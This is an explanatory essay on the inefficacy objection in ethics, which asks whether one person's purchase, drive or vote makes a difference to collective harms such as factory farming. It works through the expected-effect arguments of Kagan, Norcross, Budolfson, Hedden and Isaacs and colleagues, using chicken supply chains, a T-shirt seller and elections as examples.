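# Individual Choices and Large-Scale Technological Harm: Is One Person's Contribution Too Small to Matter?

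## What it means to say that one person's choice is too small to matter

Many people's choices together produce the harms of factory farming and climate change and, in the view of many researchers, the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, but no single choice looks big enough to matter. Moral philosophers have argued for about fifty years over what this means for the individual. One position is that a person has no reason, or too weak a reason, to change a choice if the change would not affect the collective outcome. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection to the ordinary view that people ought to stop contributing to such harms.

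A shopper is deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. A driver is considering a Sunday pleasure trip in a petrol car. A researcher has a job offer from a company that builds advanced AI systems, and she suspects that the world would be safer if nobody did that work. All three agree that the harm in question is serious, but they doubt that it has much to do with them. The shopper's doubt is easy to understand, because Tyson, the American meat company, produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 financial year. Nefsky (2018) points out in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact* that a company of that size will not change its plans over one chicken, or even twenty.

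### The objection step by step

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, calls situations of this kind collective impact cases. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, gives two conditions. If enough people make a certain choice, they can avoid or reduce serious harm; and yet it does not seem that one person's making that choice, on any given occasion, will itself make a difference. For a case like that, the objection runs as follows:

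1. If enough people chose differently, they would prevent or reduce a serious harm.
2. If one person chooses differently, the harm will be just as great.
3. A harm gives a person a reason to choose differently only if doing so would make the harm less.
4. So the harm gives no single person a reason to choose differently.

In a weaker version of the argument, if one person chose differently, the harm would almost certainly be just as great, or would be less by only a trivial amount. The conclusion is that any reason to choose differently is too weak to outweigh even a small sacrifice, such as a less enjoyable dinner.

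The conclusion follows without the statement about what enough people could do, but that statement makes the conclusion hard to accept. If a group can prevent great suffering by a readily available choice, its members should have a moral reason to make that choice. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must show either that a single person's choice does or might make a difference, or that there is a reason to make the choice even if it doesn't.

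Nefsky notes that if things will go exactly the same for the animals either way, it is unclear how their suffering could give the shopper even a weak reason to leave the chicken on the shelf, let alone a duty. Thinking about lifelong habits rather than single purchases does not obviously help. A person who would otherwise buy four chickens a month for sixty years leaves 2,880 unbought by becoming vegetarian, but a farm manager who reviews sales monthly sees a shortfall of only four each time. The objection does not affect views that do not depend on the outcome, such as the view that eating animals is intrinsically wrong whatever happens on farms.

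The modern debate starts with the British philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish in 2003 as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). It opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that somebody else would do the work if he refused. In 1980, Peter Singer considered the objection that one person's refusal to eat chicken makes no difference, and replied that a small chance of tipping the industry over a threshold is reason enough to abstain. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) drew on Glover for its thought experiments about harms too small to perceive, though Parfit allowed that an appeal to what groups do together would be less controversial (quoted in Vance 2025). Walter Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in 2005 that he could find no sound moral principle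 that forbids a Sunday drive for fun. *What's the Harm in Climate Change?* (Godoy 2017) describes the popular argument that only states and other powerful bodies must act on the climate, since an individual's acts are neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says "it makes no difference what I do" may mean any of these:

- The problem will exist whatever I do.
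- My effect is tiny.
- My effect is almost certainly zero.
- Someone else would do it anyway.

The problem will often exist whatever one person does, but that does not show that her choice makes no difference, because problems come in degrees. The climate will change whatever the driver does, as Venkatesh (2023) observes in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, but how much it changes and how much harm results are still open. Glover attributes the mistake to what *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching summary of his paper, describes as a size illusion. A donor thinks, rightly, that her gift will not make a significant difference to the famine, and wrongly infers that it will not make a significant difference to anyone, when it might save a life. For the excuse to work, the amount of harm would have to be fixed in advance. Nefsky imagines such a world, in which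 the climate has passed a point after which the worst will happen however much people cut their emissions, but the actual climate is not in that state. Similarly, the researcher does not need to think that anyone can eliminate the risk from AI, since a risk that will not go away can still be higher or lower. This shows only that one person could make a difference, not that any of the three people does.

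The claim "my effect is tiny" can describe two different situations. In the first, the effect is small compared with the whole problem but large for somebody. Paying for one poor child's schooling barely reduces global poverty, but it may transform that child's life. In the second, the effect is small for everybody. Glover considers a person who runs an electric heater during a power shortage, which may lengthen the whole community's blackout by a hundredth of a second, too little for anyone to notice. Whether that still counts as a harm is a question about what harm is, which data on power stations can't settle.

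The claim that one person's effect is almost certainly zero applies when the outcome changes only at certain thresholds. In an election, the standard example, one vote either decides the result or has no effect. The possible effect is large, so the question is how likely it is. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), a post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, calls treating a tiny chance as no chance the "rounding to zero" fallacy. Venkatesh compares taking such a chance to pulling the trigger of a gun with a bullet in only one chamber. But showing that an act has some chance of causing harm is not enough, because almost anything a person does has a minuscule chance of ending badly. The reply needs figures for the chance and for the harm, and those depend on how farms, markets and the atmosphere work. An earlier post by Chappell, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020),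 distinguishes a tiny chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a tiny difference. The two are easy to confuse because multiplying the chance by the effect can give a very small number in either case.

An act that someone else would do anyway, by contrast, may itself have an enormous effect. Venkatesh discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a chemist who must decide whether to accept a job in chemical weapons research that another scientist will otherwise take. If the rival is certain to accept and would do equivalent work, George's choice makes no difference to the weapons, however terrible they are, and weighing small chances cannot change that. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and they disagree about whether it belongs with the other cases. Nefsky treats it as a separate problem because the harm in George's case is already inevitable, whereas in collective impact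 cases the outcome still depends on what people go on to do. Venkatesh counts it as a further way for an act to make no difference, one that would remain even if every small effect mattered. For the researcher with the job offer, the classification matters less than whether the company really would find someone else and whether that person would do the same work.

### Average, marginal and expected effect

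Much of the dispute over tiny chances comes from using the word "effect" for three different quantities. A small invented example separates them.

Suppose one farm supplies a village where 100 people normally each buy one chicken a week. The farmer rears chickens in batches of 20, with just enough batches to cover the previous week's sales. If the villagers bought 81 to 100 chickens, he rears 100; if they bought 61 to 80, he rears 80; and so on down to none.

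The **average effect** is the total effect of all the purchases divided by the number of purchases. The 100 purchases together cause the farmer to rear 100 birds, so the average effect is one bird per purchase.

The **marginal effect** is the difference between what happens if one more person buys and what happens if that person doesn't. This week the other 99 villagers all buy, so sales come to 100 if the shopper buys and 99 if not. The farmer rears 100 birds either way, so the shopper's marginal effect is zero.

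She cannot be sure of that when she decides. The **expected effect** is the sum of the possible marginal effects, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose she knows that sales rarely fall far, and puts the chance that exactly 80 of the others will buy at 1 in 200. Her purchase would then be the 81st and would cause the farmer to rear another 20 birds. She treats the chance of landing on a lower boundary as zero. The expected effect is then (1/200 × 20) + (199/200 × 0), which is 0.1 of a bird.

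So the same purchase has an average effect of one bird, a marginal effect of zero and an expected effect of a tenth of a bird. People who say that buying a chicken changes nothing usually mean the marginal effect, while those who say that everyone who eats a chicken is responsible for a chicken mean the average effect. The expected effect is the natural one to use for a decision under uncertainty, and it is the one consequentialists and their critics mostly argue about.

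The three quantities do constrain each other. If we count the village's 100 purchases in order, the 1st, 21st, 41st, 61st and 81st each cause 20 birds and the other 95 cause none, so the marginal effects add up to the total. Allan Gibbard made this point in 1971 about people who cheat on gas rationing. Oxford University Press' *Does it matter if what I do doesn’t make a difference?* similarly argues that acts that each made no difference could not add up to a large one. Nefsky disputes this reasoning for effects too small to perceive, but in the village, at least some purchases in the sequence must change something.

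The shopper cannot work out from that where in the sequence she stands. If she had no idea, she might put her chance of making one of the five decisive purchases at 1 in 20, and her expected effect would be one bird, the same as the average. But she does have some idea, and it reduces her expected effect to a tenth of a bird. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, makes this objection to Singer and others who equate the expected effect with the average, arguing that people often know enough about a supply chain to think a threshold is nowhere near.

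### Which moral theories are in trouble

The objection is most awkward for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, because a consequentialist has no grounds to condemn an act without relevant consequences. Most criticisms of consequentialism come from outside. Critics imagine, say, a surgeon who kills one patient to save several others with the organs, and consequentialists can reply that they reject the intuition that the surgeon acts wrongly. Inefficacy, as Budolfson says, gives rise to an internal critique. Consequentialists themselves think that factory farming is a disaster and that people should stop paying for it, so their theory ought to handle this kind of case best.

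Consequentialism can even recommend buying the chicken, rather than merely fail to condemn it. If one purchase has no expected effect on the animals, the shopper's enjoyment is the only welfare left to count, even if everything Singer claims about the weight of animal suffering and the triviality of taste is true. Budolfson imagines a society of consequentialists in which factory farmers deliberately rear surplus animals, so that the surplus always absorbs one customer's abstention. By inflicting more suffering, the farmers would have made it unobjectionable, on consequentialist grounds, to buy their products. This possibility is a problem for the theory even if real supply chains turn out to be quite sensitive to individual purchases.

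Theories based on rights can also struggle to explain why someone should not buy a chicken if the purchase makes no difference. They can explain why it is wrong to join a gang that is beating someone, even if the extra blows leave the victim no worse off, because joining in violates the victim's rights. But buying a chicken is not much like joining an assault. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, Budolfson assumes for the sake of argument that the purchase makes no difference. On that assumption, the shopper does not add to anyone's suffering. She may not even benefit the people who cause it, because although the supermarket gets her money, a purchase too small to alter how many birds a farm rears should also be too small to alter the farm's profits. Nor is she free-riding on others' sacrifices, since most of these cases involve no successful cooperation. Most rights theorists also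 accept that effects on welfare supply some moral reasons, so they too lose one of the obvious explanations of why she should abstain. If her purchase does affect production, the arguments about suffering and profits fail.

Chappell thinks that many writers have misjudged what would count as a failure for consequentialism. In his view, if a person really cannot prevent a harm, a theory can sensibly imply that he should not bother trying, and the blame lies with the people causing the harm. A theory fails only if people who all follow it correctly together produce an outcome that they all reject. He applies this test to slack in supply chains by comparing the number of people who would have to abstain to reach the next threshold with the number who would abstain if morality required it. If too few would abstain, the whole group is powerless, and the advice to the individual matches the advice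 to the group. If enough would, he argues, none of them has grounds for confidence that one more abstainer would make no difference.

The second half of that argument is open to question. Suppose that 20 of the 100 villagers are consequentialists, and that each is certain the other 99 villagers will buy. Each correctly sees that abstaining alone would leave the farmer rearing 100 birds, so each buys. If all 20 had abstained, the farmer would have sold 80 birds and reared 20 fewer, which all 20 would have preferred. Chappell's conclusion holds only if consequentialists are unsure enough about one another, or can coordinate. Budolfson asserts, in the title of a preprint in a 2024 collection from the Institute for Futures Studies, that morality is sometimes "dramatically directly collectively self-defeating". Chappell concedes that critics can make the more modest complaint that consequentialism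 sometimes gives verdicts that conflict with common sense. This complaint is closer to Budolfson's argument in his 2018 paper, and it depends much more on how likely one purchase or car journey is to do any harm.

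## A small chance of a large effect

Consequentialists usually answer the inefficacy objection as Singer did, by arguing that a small chance of crossing a threshold is reason enough to abstain. Alastair Norcross restated this argument in 2004 and Shelly Kagan in 2011, both using Singer's example of chickens. The argument applies only where harm occurs at thresholds, and Nefsky doubts that every collective impact case has them.

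### One chicken, whatever the size of the order

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25. He pays no attention to whether he has sold 7, 13 or 23 birds, but when he has sold 25 he orders another crate, and a farm raises and kills another 25 chickens. A customer who can't see the count is like the village shopper with no idea where she stands, so her expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. Kagan then drops the figure of 25 and argues more generally:

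1. The butcher wants neither to run out of chickens nor to pile up rotting ones, so his orders follow his sales.
2. There is therefore some number T such that every T-th purchase, more or less, leads him to order another T chickens.
3. A buyer with no idea where the count stands has a 1 in T chance of triggering an order.
4. Her expected effect is 1/T × T, which is one chicken.
5. If a chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys eating it, the expected harm of the purchase exceeds the expected benefit.

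Because T cancels out, the buyer doesn't need to know it. Kagan admits that real supply chains have more stages. The butcher's supplier may wait for several orders before calling the farm, and the farm may expand only by a thousand birds at a time. He reasons that the extra stages make T larger, which lowers the chance of triggering an order and raises the size of the order by the same factor.

Kagan also corrects one detail. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total sales are an exact multiple of 25. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, the 50th customer triggers the order for a second crate, but the next customer would have triggered it if she had stayed at home, so nobody's purchase makes a difference. If the butcher sells exactly 50, every purchase makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one customer had stayed at home. A buyer who knows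 nothing about the total should again put the chance that her purchase makes a difference at 1 in 25. The expected effect is still one chicken, but it now depends on what she knows about total sales rather than about her place in the queue.

In a passage that Budolfson quotes in full, Norcross supposes that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year, and that the industry responds only when 10,000 of them give up chicken. Those 10,000 people remove demand for 250,000 birds a year. One person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, so her expected effect is 1/10,000 × 250,000, or 25 birds a year, exactly the number she would have eaten. Norcross calls the figure of 10,000 a guess and thinks the result doesn't depend on it. If the industry responded only to a million people, the chance would be a hundred times smaller and the reduction a hundred times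 larger, so the expected effect would still be 25 birds a year.

All three philosophers' arguments require the buyer to be uncertain whether his choice will make a difference. Norcross makes an exception if it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken. Singer's version holds only "as long as I have no idea" whether his own decision is the one that takes demand below the threshold. Kagan imagines a telephone caller who proves to him that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. His own purchase would be the 67th, so he knows that it will do no harm, and he accepts that consequentialism then gives him no reason to abstain. Harris and Galvin (2012), in *‘Pass the Cocoamone, Please’*, give a more realistic example, in which someone considers buying the last chicken sandwich at a Wendy's in Kingman, Arizona, at three in the morning. Kagan thinks such cases are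 rare, but Budolfson thinks buyers usually know enough to be in roughly the same position as Kagan after the call.

### Budolfson's T-shirt seller

In his counterexample, a man called Richard prints paper T-shirts and sells them online. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of each month, even though he has sold only 14,000 to 16,000 a month for many years. A neighbour buys the leftovers to burn in a stove. Richard would print 25,000 only if he had sold more than 18,000 the month before.

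Richard's business would produce 5,000 extra shirts if sales crossed a threshold. Someone reasoning in Kagan's way might give each purchase a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, and conclude that each purchase adds one shirt in expectation. Budolfson thinks the expected number is essentially zero for a customer who knows all these facts, because there is virtually no chance that sales will reach exactly 18,001.

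He doesn't calculate the figure, but doing so is easy with an assumption about how sales vary. Suppose that the number of shirts other customers buy follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. Sales then fall between 14,000 and 16,000 in about 95% of months. The customer's purchase triggers the larger print run only if the others buy exactly 18,000, which is six standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is about 1 in 82 billion. Multiplying this chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about 0.00000006 of a shirt.

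Now suppose a customer buying the same shirt from the same man knows much less. She knows that a threshold and current sales both lie somewhere in the same range of 5,000 shirts, but has no idea where. She should put her chance of hitting the threshold at about 1 in 5,000, so her expected effect is about one shirt. The table adds two buyers between these extremes, who know where the threshold is but are less sure about sales.

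| What the buyer knows | Chance of triggering the larger print run | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 18,000; sales about 15,000, standard deviation 500 | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
| The same, with a standard deviation of 1,000 | 1 in 226,000 | 0.02 |
| The same, with a standard deviation of 2,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.3 |
| Only that the threshold is somewhere in a 5,000-wide range containing current sales | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |

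Doubling the standard deviation from 500 to 1,000 raises the expected effect by a factor of more than 300,000. Richard's steady record is good evidence against a standard deviation of 1,000, since sales would then fall outside his usual range in about a third of months. It is weaker evidence against a single extreme month. Suppose the customer allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of something strange, such as a celebrity wearing the shirt, after which sales could be anything up to 50,000. That possibility adds 1/1,000 × 1/50,000 × 5,000, or 0.0001 of a shirt, to the expected effect, which is over a thousand times the figure from the bell curve. The effect is still close to zero, so Budolfson is right about Richard's customers, but the figure of 1 in 82 billion depends mostly on the shape of the curve chosen for the calculation.

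### The missing premise

Budolfson argues that Singer, Norcross and Kagan need a premise they haven't stated. In his reconstruction, the buyer knows that some number of people within a range of n will act in a certain way, with a total effect of E, but she doesn't know how many. From this, the three philosophers conclude that the expected effect of her own act is E divided by n. That doesn't follow if she knows more, as the village shopper did.

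The conclusion also requires the premise that no further evidence is available about the effect of the individual's own act. Budolfson grants that someone in complete ignorance might use a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities she can't tell apart. But he thinks the extra premise is almost always false, because people know, or can find out, that supply chains contain buffers. In his view the buffers don't need to be large, as long as they are reliably there. The chance of making a difference depends somewhat on how many other people are involved, but much more on how far current demand is from the nearest threshold.

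He also argues that an effect often doesn't grow in proportion as the chance of causing it shrinks. If a customer puts her chance of being decisive at 1 in 82 billion, her expected effect is one shirt only if Richard would respond to his 18,001st sale by printing 82 billion more.

Budolfson supports this with a parody, rewriting Norcross's passage to be about electricity, in which 250,000 customers each use 25 units of power a year. The conclusion is then that one household can expect to reduce generation by about as much as it stops using. He thinks this is plainly wrong, because one house turning off its lights changes the neighbourhood's voltage too little for a power company to measure. The parody won't persuade anyone who thinks that switching off the lights does save power in expectation. The T-shirt case is more convincing because Budolfson made up the business, so he can say exactly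 where the threshold is.

### How much does a shopper know?

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), Brian Hedden says he thinks that meat buyers are not in the position of Richard's customers. He points out that thresholds still exist when there are buffers. A buffer helps determine where they are, generally by putting them farther apart, and Kagan had already allowed that they might be few and widely spaced. To be confident that she is nowhere near a threshold, a shopper would need detailed evidence of where the thresholds lie, given the buffers, and of how many chickens everyone else will buy. Budolfson's description of Richard's case includes both facts. Hedden says that he has no idea, even approximately, how many chickens people eat worldwide each year. He doubts that even industry experts could say roughly where the thresholds are, especially for production over the long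 run.

He accepts that logic alone can't prove that buying a chicken has bad expected consequences. Expected effects depend on a person's evidence, and an evil demon could plant misleading evidence that convinced every buyer that no threshold was close. Better evidence will also usually lower a buyer's estimate of her effect. In Kagan's example, a telephone caller tells a buyer how many other buyers there are. Before the call, her expected effect is one chicken. In 24 cases out of 25, she would learn that her purchase has no effect. In the remaining case, she would learn that it condemns 25 chickens. The average over the 25 possible calls is still one chicken. So most buyers who learned the full facts would find that their purchase was harmless, but a buyer can't use that as an excuse before she has learned them.

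Hedden also assumes that when a buffer makes an effect less likely, it makes the effect correspondingly larger. Budolfson argues that this is false for cattle because ranchers barely adjust their herds when prices move slightly. Hedden answers that lower profits will push some ranchers out of the business over the following years.

Hedden raises a more troublesome possibility in a footnote. A buyer could know that demand is far from any threshold without knowing the level of demand or where the thresholds are. For example, she might know only that Richard arranges his business so that sales never come near a threshold. This may be the best way to read Budolfson's remark that what matters about buffers is their reliability. Hedden sees little reason to expect this pattern in meat, because many producers act independently, and none of them can set world output or is likely to care much about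 exact world demand.

*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) gives an example that strengthens his answer. One grocer orders exactly as many chickens as he expects to sell next month. Another always orders a thousand more than he expects to sell, and the surplus ends up as dog food or in a dumpster. The second grocer keeps a large buffer, but his order depends on his sales just as the first grocer's does, so a purchase from him has the same expected effect. Waste excuses the buyer only when the grocer's order stays fixed as sales change, as Richard's does.

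### Uncertainty about a whole country's demand

In *Counting Your Chickens* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2024), Isaacs, Lerner and Russell go further than Hedden. They agree with Budolfson that the chance of affecting n chickens need not be 1 in n, so they start from large numbers of purchases instead of Kagan's rule. Using an estimate from agricultural economists, they assume that a million extra chicken purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more birds. The increase is smaller than a million mainly because the extra demand raises the price, which leads other people to buy less. Each of the million purchases therefore adds 0.76 of a bird on average, and the question is whether a single purchase could have an expected effect far below that.

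Their first argument is that a purchase with an expected effect close to zero would have to be special in some way. The expected effects of the million purchases, taken one after another, add up to 760,000. If the first had almost no expected effect, some later ones would need an above-average effect. But a million purchases spread across the country come to fewer than three per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if buying a chicken in one shop had a much larger effect because other customers there had bought two or three more, or because customers at thousands of distant shops had. The argument can fail for someone with inside knowledge, such as an employee who can tell from her own shop's ordering policy and monthly sales that a purchase there is especially unlikely to matter.

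The second argument doesn't assume that one purchase has much the same effect as another. Even if production responds to demand in huge, widely separated jumps, a buyer's uncertainty about total demand smooths them out. Suppose, to simplify, that she thinks other Americans are equally likely to buy any number of chickens between 9 and 10 billion this year. Her expected effect is the average effect of one more purchase over every starting point in that range. These effects add up to the whole difference in production between a year with 9 billion purchases and a year with 10 billion. Her expected effect is therefore that difference divided by a billion, wherever in the range the jumps occur.

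Isaacs and colleagues then replace the flat range with a bell curve that peaks at 9.6 billion and has a standard deviation of 10 million. Even someone this well informed, who is 95% confident that the total lies between 9.58 and 9.62 billion, gives no range of a million birds more than about a 4% probability. If a million extra purchases never raise expected production by more than two million birds, one purchase has an expected effect of at least 0.76 − (0.04 × 2), or 0.68 of a chicken. Isaacs and colleagues warn against taking the exact figure literally, but think it shows that the true effect is not several orders of magnitude smaller than the average.

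In the worked version of Richard's case, the standard deviation of sales is 500 and the next print run is 5,000 larger, so the buyer's uncertainty is only a tenth of that increase. In the chicken calculation, the standard deviation is 10 million and production responds to changes of a million, so the uncertainty is ten times the relevant change. Hedden's reply requires a buyer who is largely ignorant about both thresholds and demand, whereas the bell-curve argument would work even for a buyer who knew every threshold, provided that she was unsure enough about demand.

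The calculation also assumes that, given the buyer's uncertainty, the level of demand carries no information about how producers would respond to it. This excludes Hedden's problem case, in which a seller keeps thresholds away from the actual level of demand. The calculation also treats all chickens as interchangeable, so it gives the expected effect of a typical purchase, not of a purchase from a shop the buyer knows to be wasteful.

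Isaacs and colleagues apply their reasoning to a case that looks as bad for them as Richard's. The philosopher Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens every month to make just under 20 million sandwiches. It keeps the same order while monthly demand stays between 19.9 and 20 million, and orders 5,000 fewer chickens if demand falls below 19.9 million. They calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, which is one chicken's worth, raises the expected number of chickens ordered by more than 0.08, even if demand has stayed inside the band every month for ten years. They leave out the details, but part of the explanation must be that ten years supplies only 120 monthly observations, too few to rule out a change every decade or two. They add that a critic could imagine a chain whose order hadn't changed for a hundred years, which would make the expected effect smaller.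 To bring it below 0.001 of a chicken, they say, a buyer would have to be more than 99% confident that the chain's customers will eat between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens this month. They find it implausible that anyone should have such precise beliefs about the market as a whole.

They also reply to Budolfson's suggestion that a shopper's signal fades as it passes from shop to wholesaler to farm. Suppose that only one in ten of a shop's orders reaches the wholesaler, and only one in ten of the wholesaler's orders reaches the farm. Then 1% of the signals get through, whether they come from one purchase or a million. But economists can observe that large changes in demand do affect production, so the losses can't be nearly total. This reply addresses noise in the supply chain, but it doesn't by itself address buffers, which can absorb a small change completely and let a large one through.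 For that they need the arguments about typical purchases and uncertain demand.

The moral argument can succeed even if the expected effect of a purchase is much less than one chicken. A broiler chicken typically spends 40 days on a factory farm, so causing a quarter of a chicken in expectation would be like causing a whole chicken to spend ten days there. Hedden thinks it plausible that the suffering of one chicken outweighs the extra pleasure of eating a hundred of them. If so, an expected effect of about 0.01 of a chicken is enough. If chickens suffer much less than that, the expected effect would have to be larger.

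### The decisive vote

An election is a useful second example because everybody knows where the threshold is. A vote changes the winner only if the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* has a version of the expected-effect argument for voting, and Budolfson thinks voting illustrates his objection to that argument. If voters have very reliable information that one candidate has a solid lead in a large election, the chance of casting the decisive vote is close to zero. Isaacs and colleagues, following the philosopher Zach Barnett, reply that in competitive elections the chance is often greater than 1 in N, where N is the number of voters.

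These claims are about different elections, and the expected value of a vote can vary greatly from one election to another. Suppose that a million other people will vote and that a forecaster expects an even split, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The chance of an exact tie among them is about 1 in 50,000, or twenty times one in a million. If the forecaster instead expects a 60–40 result with the same uncertainty, the chance is about 1 in 13 billion. If the better candidate's victory would be worth $10 to each of a million people, one vote for that candidate is worth $200 in expectation in the close election and less than a tenth of a cent in the lopsided one, although the electorate is the same size in both. A voter should also allow for possibly having picked the wrong candidate, as Hedden notes. If she is 75% sure of her judgement, the $200 falls to $100.

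Budolfson and Hedden disagree about whether voters or shoppers are better informed. Budolfson accepts that voters may lack reliable information about a candidate's lead, but he thinks that anyone who investigates a large market will usually find dependable buffers. Hedden says that voters can learn from polls roughly how far they are from the threshold, and that shoppers have nothing similar. Hedden's view seems more plausible. Voters know in advance that nearly every large election is decided by hundreds or thousands of votes, but that is what one would expect if the chance of a tie were 1 in 50,000. Similarly, a shopper who knows that most purchases are absorbed by a buffer knows only that her chance of making a difference is small. She would need something like a poll to know that it is much smaller than Kagan thought.

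### Ignoring very small chances

Someone might accept all this and still refuse to let a 1 in 10,000 chance affect what she buys for dinner, because she thinks a chance can be too small to be worth multiplying by the effect. Budolfson, by contrast, does multiply the two, as Kagan does, and gets a small number.

Isaacs and colleagues cite psychological research that found people often round small probabilities down to zero when they judge expected effects intuitively. They offer this as a reason to distrust the strong feeling that the staff behind the meat counter would do nothing differently if one customer stayed away. That feeling may be right about what will almost certainly happen, but we can't use it to tell whether the chance of a different outcome is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

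There is a respectable argument for ignoring chances below some cutoff. Suppose a stranger promises you an astronomically large reward in return for your savings. If you are willing to multiply any chance by any benefit, he can always make up for the tiny chance that he is honest by promising more. Many people conclude that some chances must be too small to count. Hedden disagrees, writing that expected value calculations take account of every probability, however small, and that no minimum chance is necessary for an act to be wrong. He does recognise cases where the chance is exactly zero. Imagine infinitely many people, each with a switch. They will all spend eternity in heaven if only finitely many of them flip their switches, and in hell if infinitely many do. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has an expected-value reason to leave the switch alone,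 even with these stakes.

Parfit counted ignoring small chances among his five mistakes in moral mathematics. He thought we should not ignore them when the stakes are large enough, or when people will take the same small chance very many times. In his example, each of a nuclear reactor's many components has a one in a million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored every chance of that size would approve the design. With a thousand such components in each of a hundred reactors, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

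Meat purchases resemble the components in that respect. Suppose that one purchase in a thousand triggers an order for a thousand chickens. A person who buys 25 chickens a year for sixty years makes 1,500 purchases, and if the purchases are independent, the chance that at least one triggers an order is about 78%. She could ignore the small chance on each shopping trip and still probably cause a thousand chickens to suffer. Anyone who defends a cutoff has to say whether it applies to one purchase or to a lifetime of purchases, and it is hard to see why one purchase should be the right unit. Grouping purchases does not rescue the argument for T-shirts, because a customer who bought from Richard 1,500 times would still have only about a 1 in 55 million chance of triggering the larger print run.

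A shopper may also be unsure which philosopher is right about the market. *The Causal Inefficacy Objection is Provably Wrong*, a blog post that defends the threshold argument, claims that even a small chance that the objection fails is enough to condemn eating meat, given how much animals suffer. The title is too strong, since the post concedes that the argument fails for a buyer who knows where the thresholds are. The point about uncertainty is a good one, but whether it rules out a purchase depends on how bad the suffering is compared with the pleasure of eating meat. Suppose that a shopper gives 90% probability to Budolfson's view, on which her purchase has almost no expected effect, and 10% to the estimate of 0.68 of a chicken. Her expected effect is then about 0.07 of a chicken. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, as Hedden suggests, she should not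 buy the chicken. If it outweighs the pleasure of eating no more than ten, the expected benefit of buying the chicken is greater than the expected harm.

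## How a food purchase reaches the farm

Budolfson and his opponents disagree mainly about how shops, wholesalers and farms behave. If these firms adjust their orders to their sales, a shopper who decides not to buy a chicken has a reasonable chance of reducing the number that farms raise. If surplus stock absorbs small changes in sales, she has almost no chance. The economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman argue in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018) that firms do adjust their orders.

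### One unsold chicken

Suppose a customer who usually buys a chicken on Fridays doesn't buy one this week. The shop's stock record now shows one more chicken than it otherwise would. Modern grocery shops track each sale at the checkout and order replacements automatically, according to McMullen and Halteman. If the chicken is still in date on Saturday, somebody else can buy it, and the shop needs one fewer from its next delivery. An unsold chicken can therefore affect a later order, whereas votes in one election don't count towards the next.

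If the bird passes its date first, the shop throws it away or sells it for pet food, and the stock record ends up the same as if the bird had been bought. The missed sale can then affect orders only through the shop's forecast. Suppose that each week the shop orders its average weekly sales over the last ten weeks, plus eight spare birds. One missed sale lowers that average by a tenth of a bird in each of the next ten weeks, which adds up to one bird. If the supplier sells only cases of ten, the order usually won't change. Occasionally, though, the lower average will mean the shop needs one case fewer, and it will order ten fewer birds.

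When one shop orders less, a wholesaler can absorb the change by sending the unsold case to another shop or selling it at a discount. If the wholesaler matches its purchases to its total shipments, it passes the change on to its suppliers. McMullen and Halteman say that large distributors know how fast chickens are selling across their network, and that they waste less than small local distributors because they serve so many shops. If that is right, a long supply chain may respond to customers better than a short one.

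In the American chicken industry, the company that processes the birds typically also hatches the chicks and contracts with farmers, known as growers, to raise them. When sales are slightly weak, the company can cut its prices or accept a small loss for a while. It can also hatch fewer chicks, send the next flock later or leave a grower without a contract. Growers have little say in these decisions. Many have heavy debts and only short-term contracts, and a fall in demand can easily leave them without birds for a season.

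McMullen and Halteman estimate the size of this last step. A large grower raises an average of 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a company can make is to send one grower's chicks a day late, about one purchase in 900 triggers a delay. Each delay means 900 fewer birds that year, so the expected effect is again one bird. The calculation assumes that a purchase is as likely to fall on a threshold as at any other point, which Budolfson denies.

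### Waste, ranchers and grazing permits

In *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, Budolfson (2015) expects slack at every stage of the supply chain. Meat goes out of date in the wholesaler's locker and on the supermarket shelf, and then goes to a dog food plant or becomes feed for other animals. He suggests that because of this slack, even a lifetime of one person's purchases may make no difference to production. He also doubts that the people who set prices and quantities pay close attention to the market. He describes the bidders at cattle auctions as "often distracted and occasionally irrational", and says much the same about executives in boardrooms.

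Budolfson's most detailed evidence is about American beef. Ranchers who own their land consider how much money they have, how many animals the land can support, what feed and bull semen cost, and what price they expect from feedlots, the yards that fatten cattle for slaughter. Budolfson thinks small changes in the feedlot price matter least. A rancher who has decided to invest in cattle tends to raise as many as he can afford and accept whatever profit results. If conditions get worse, many ranchers feed their animals less or even send the whole herd to slaughter early.

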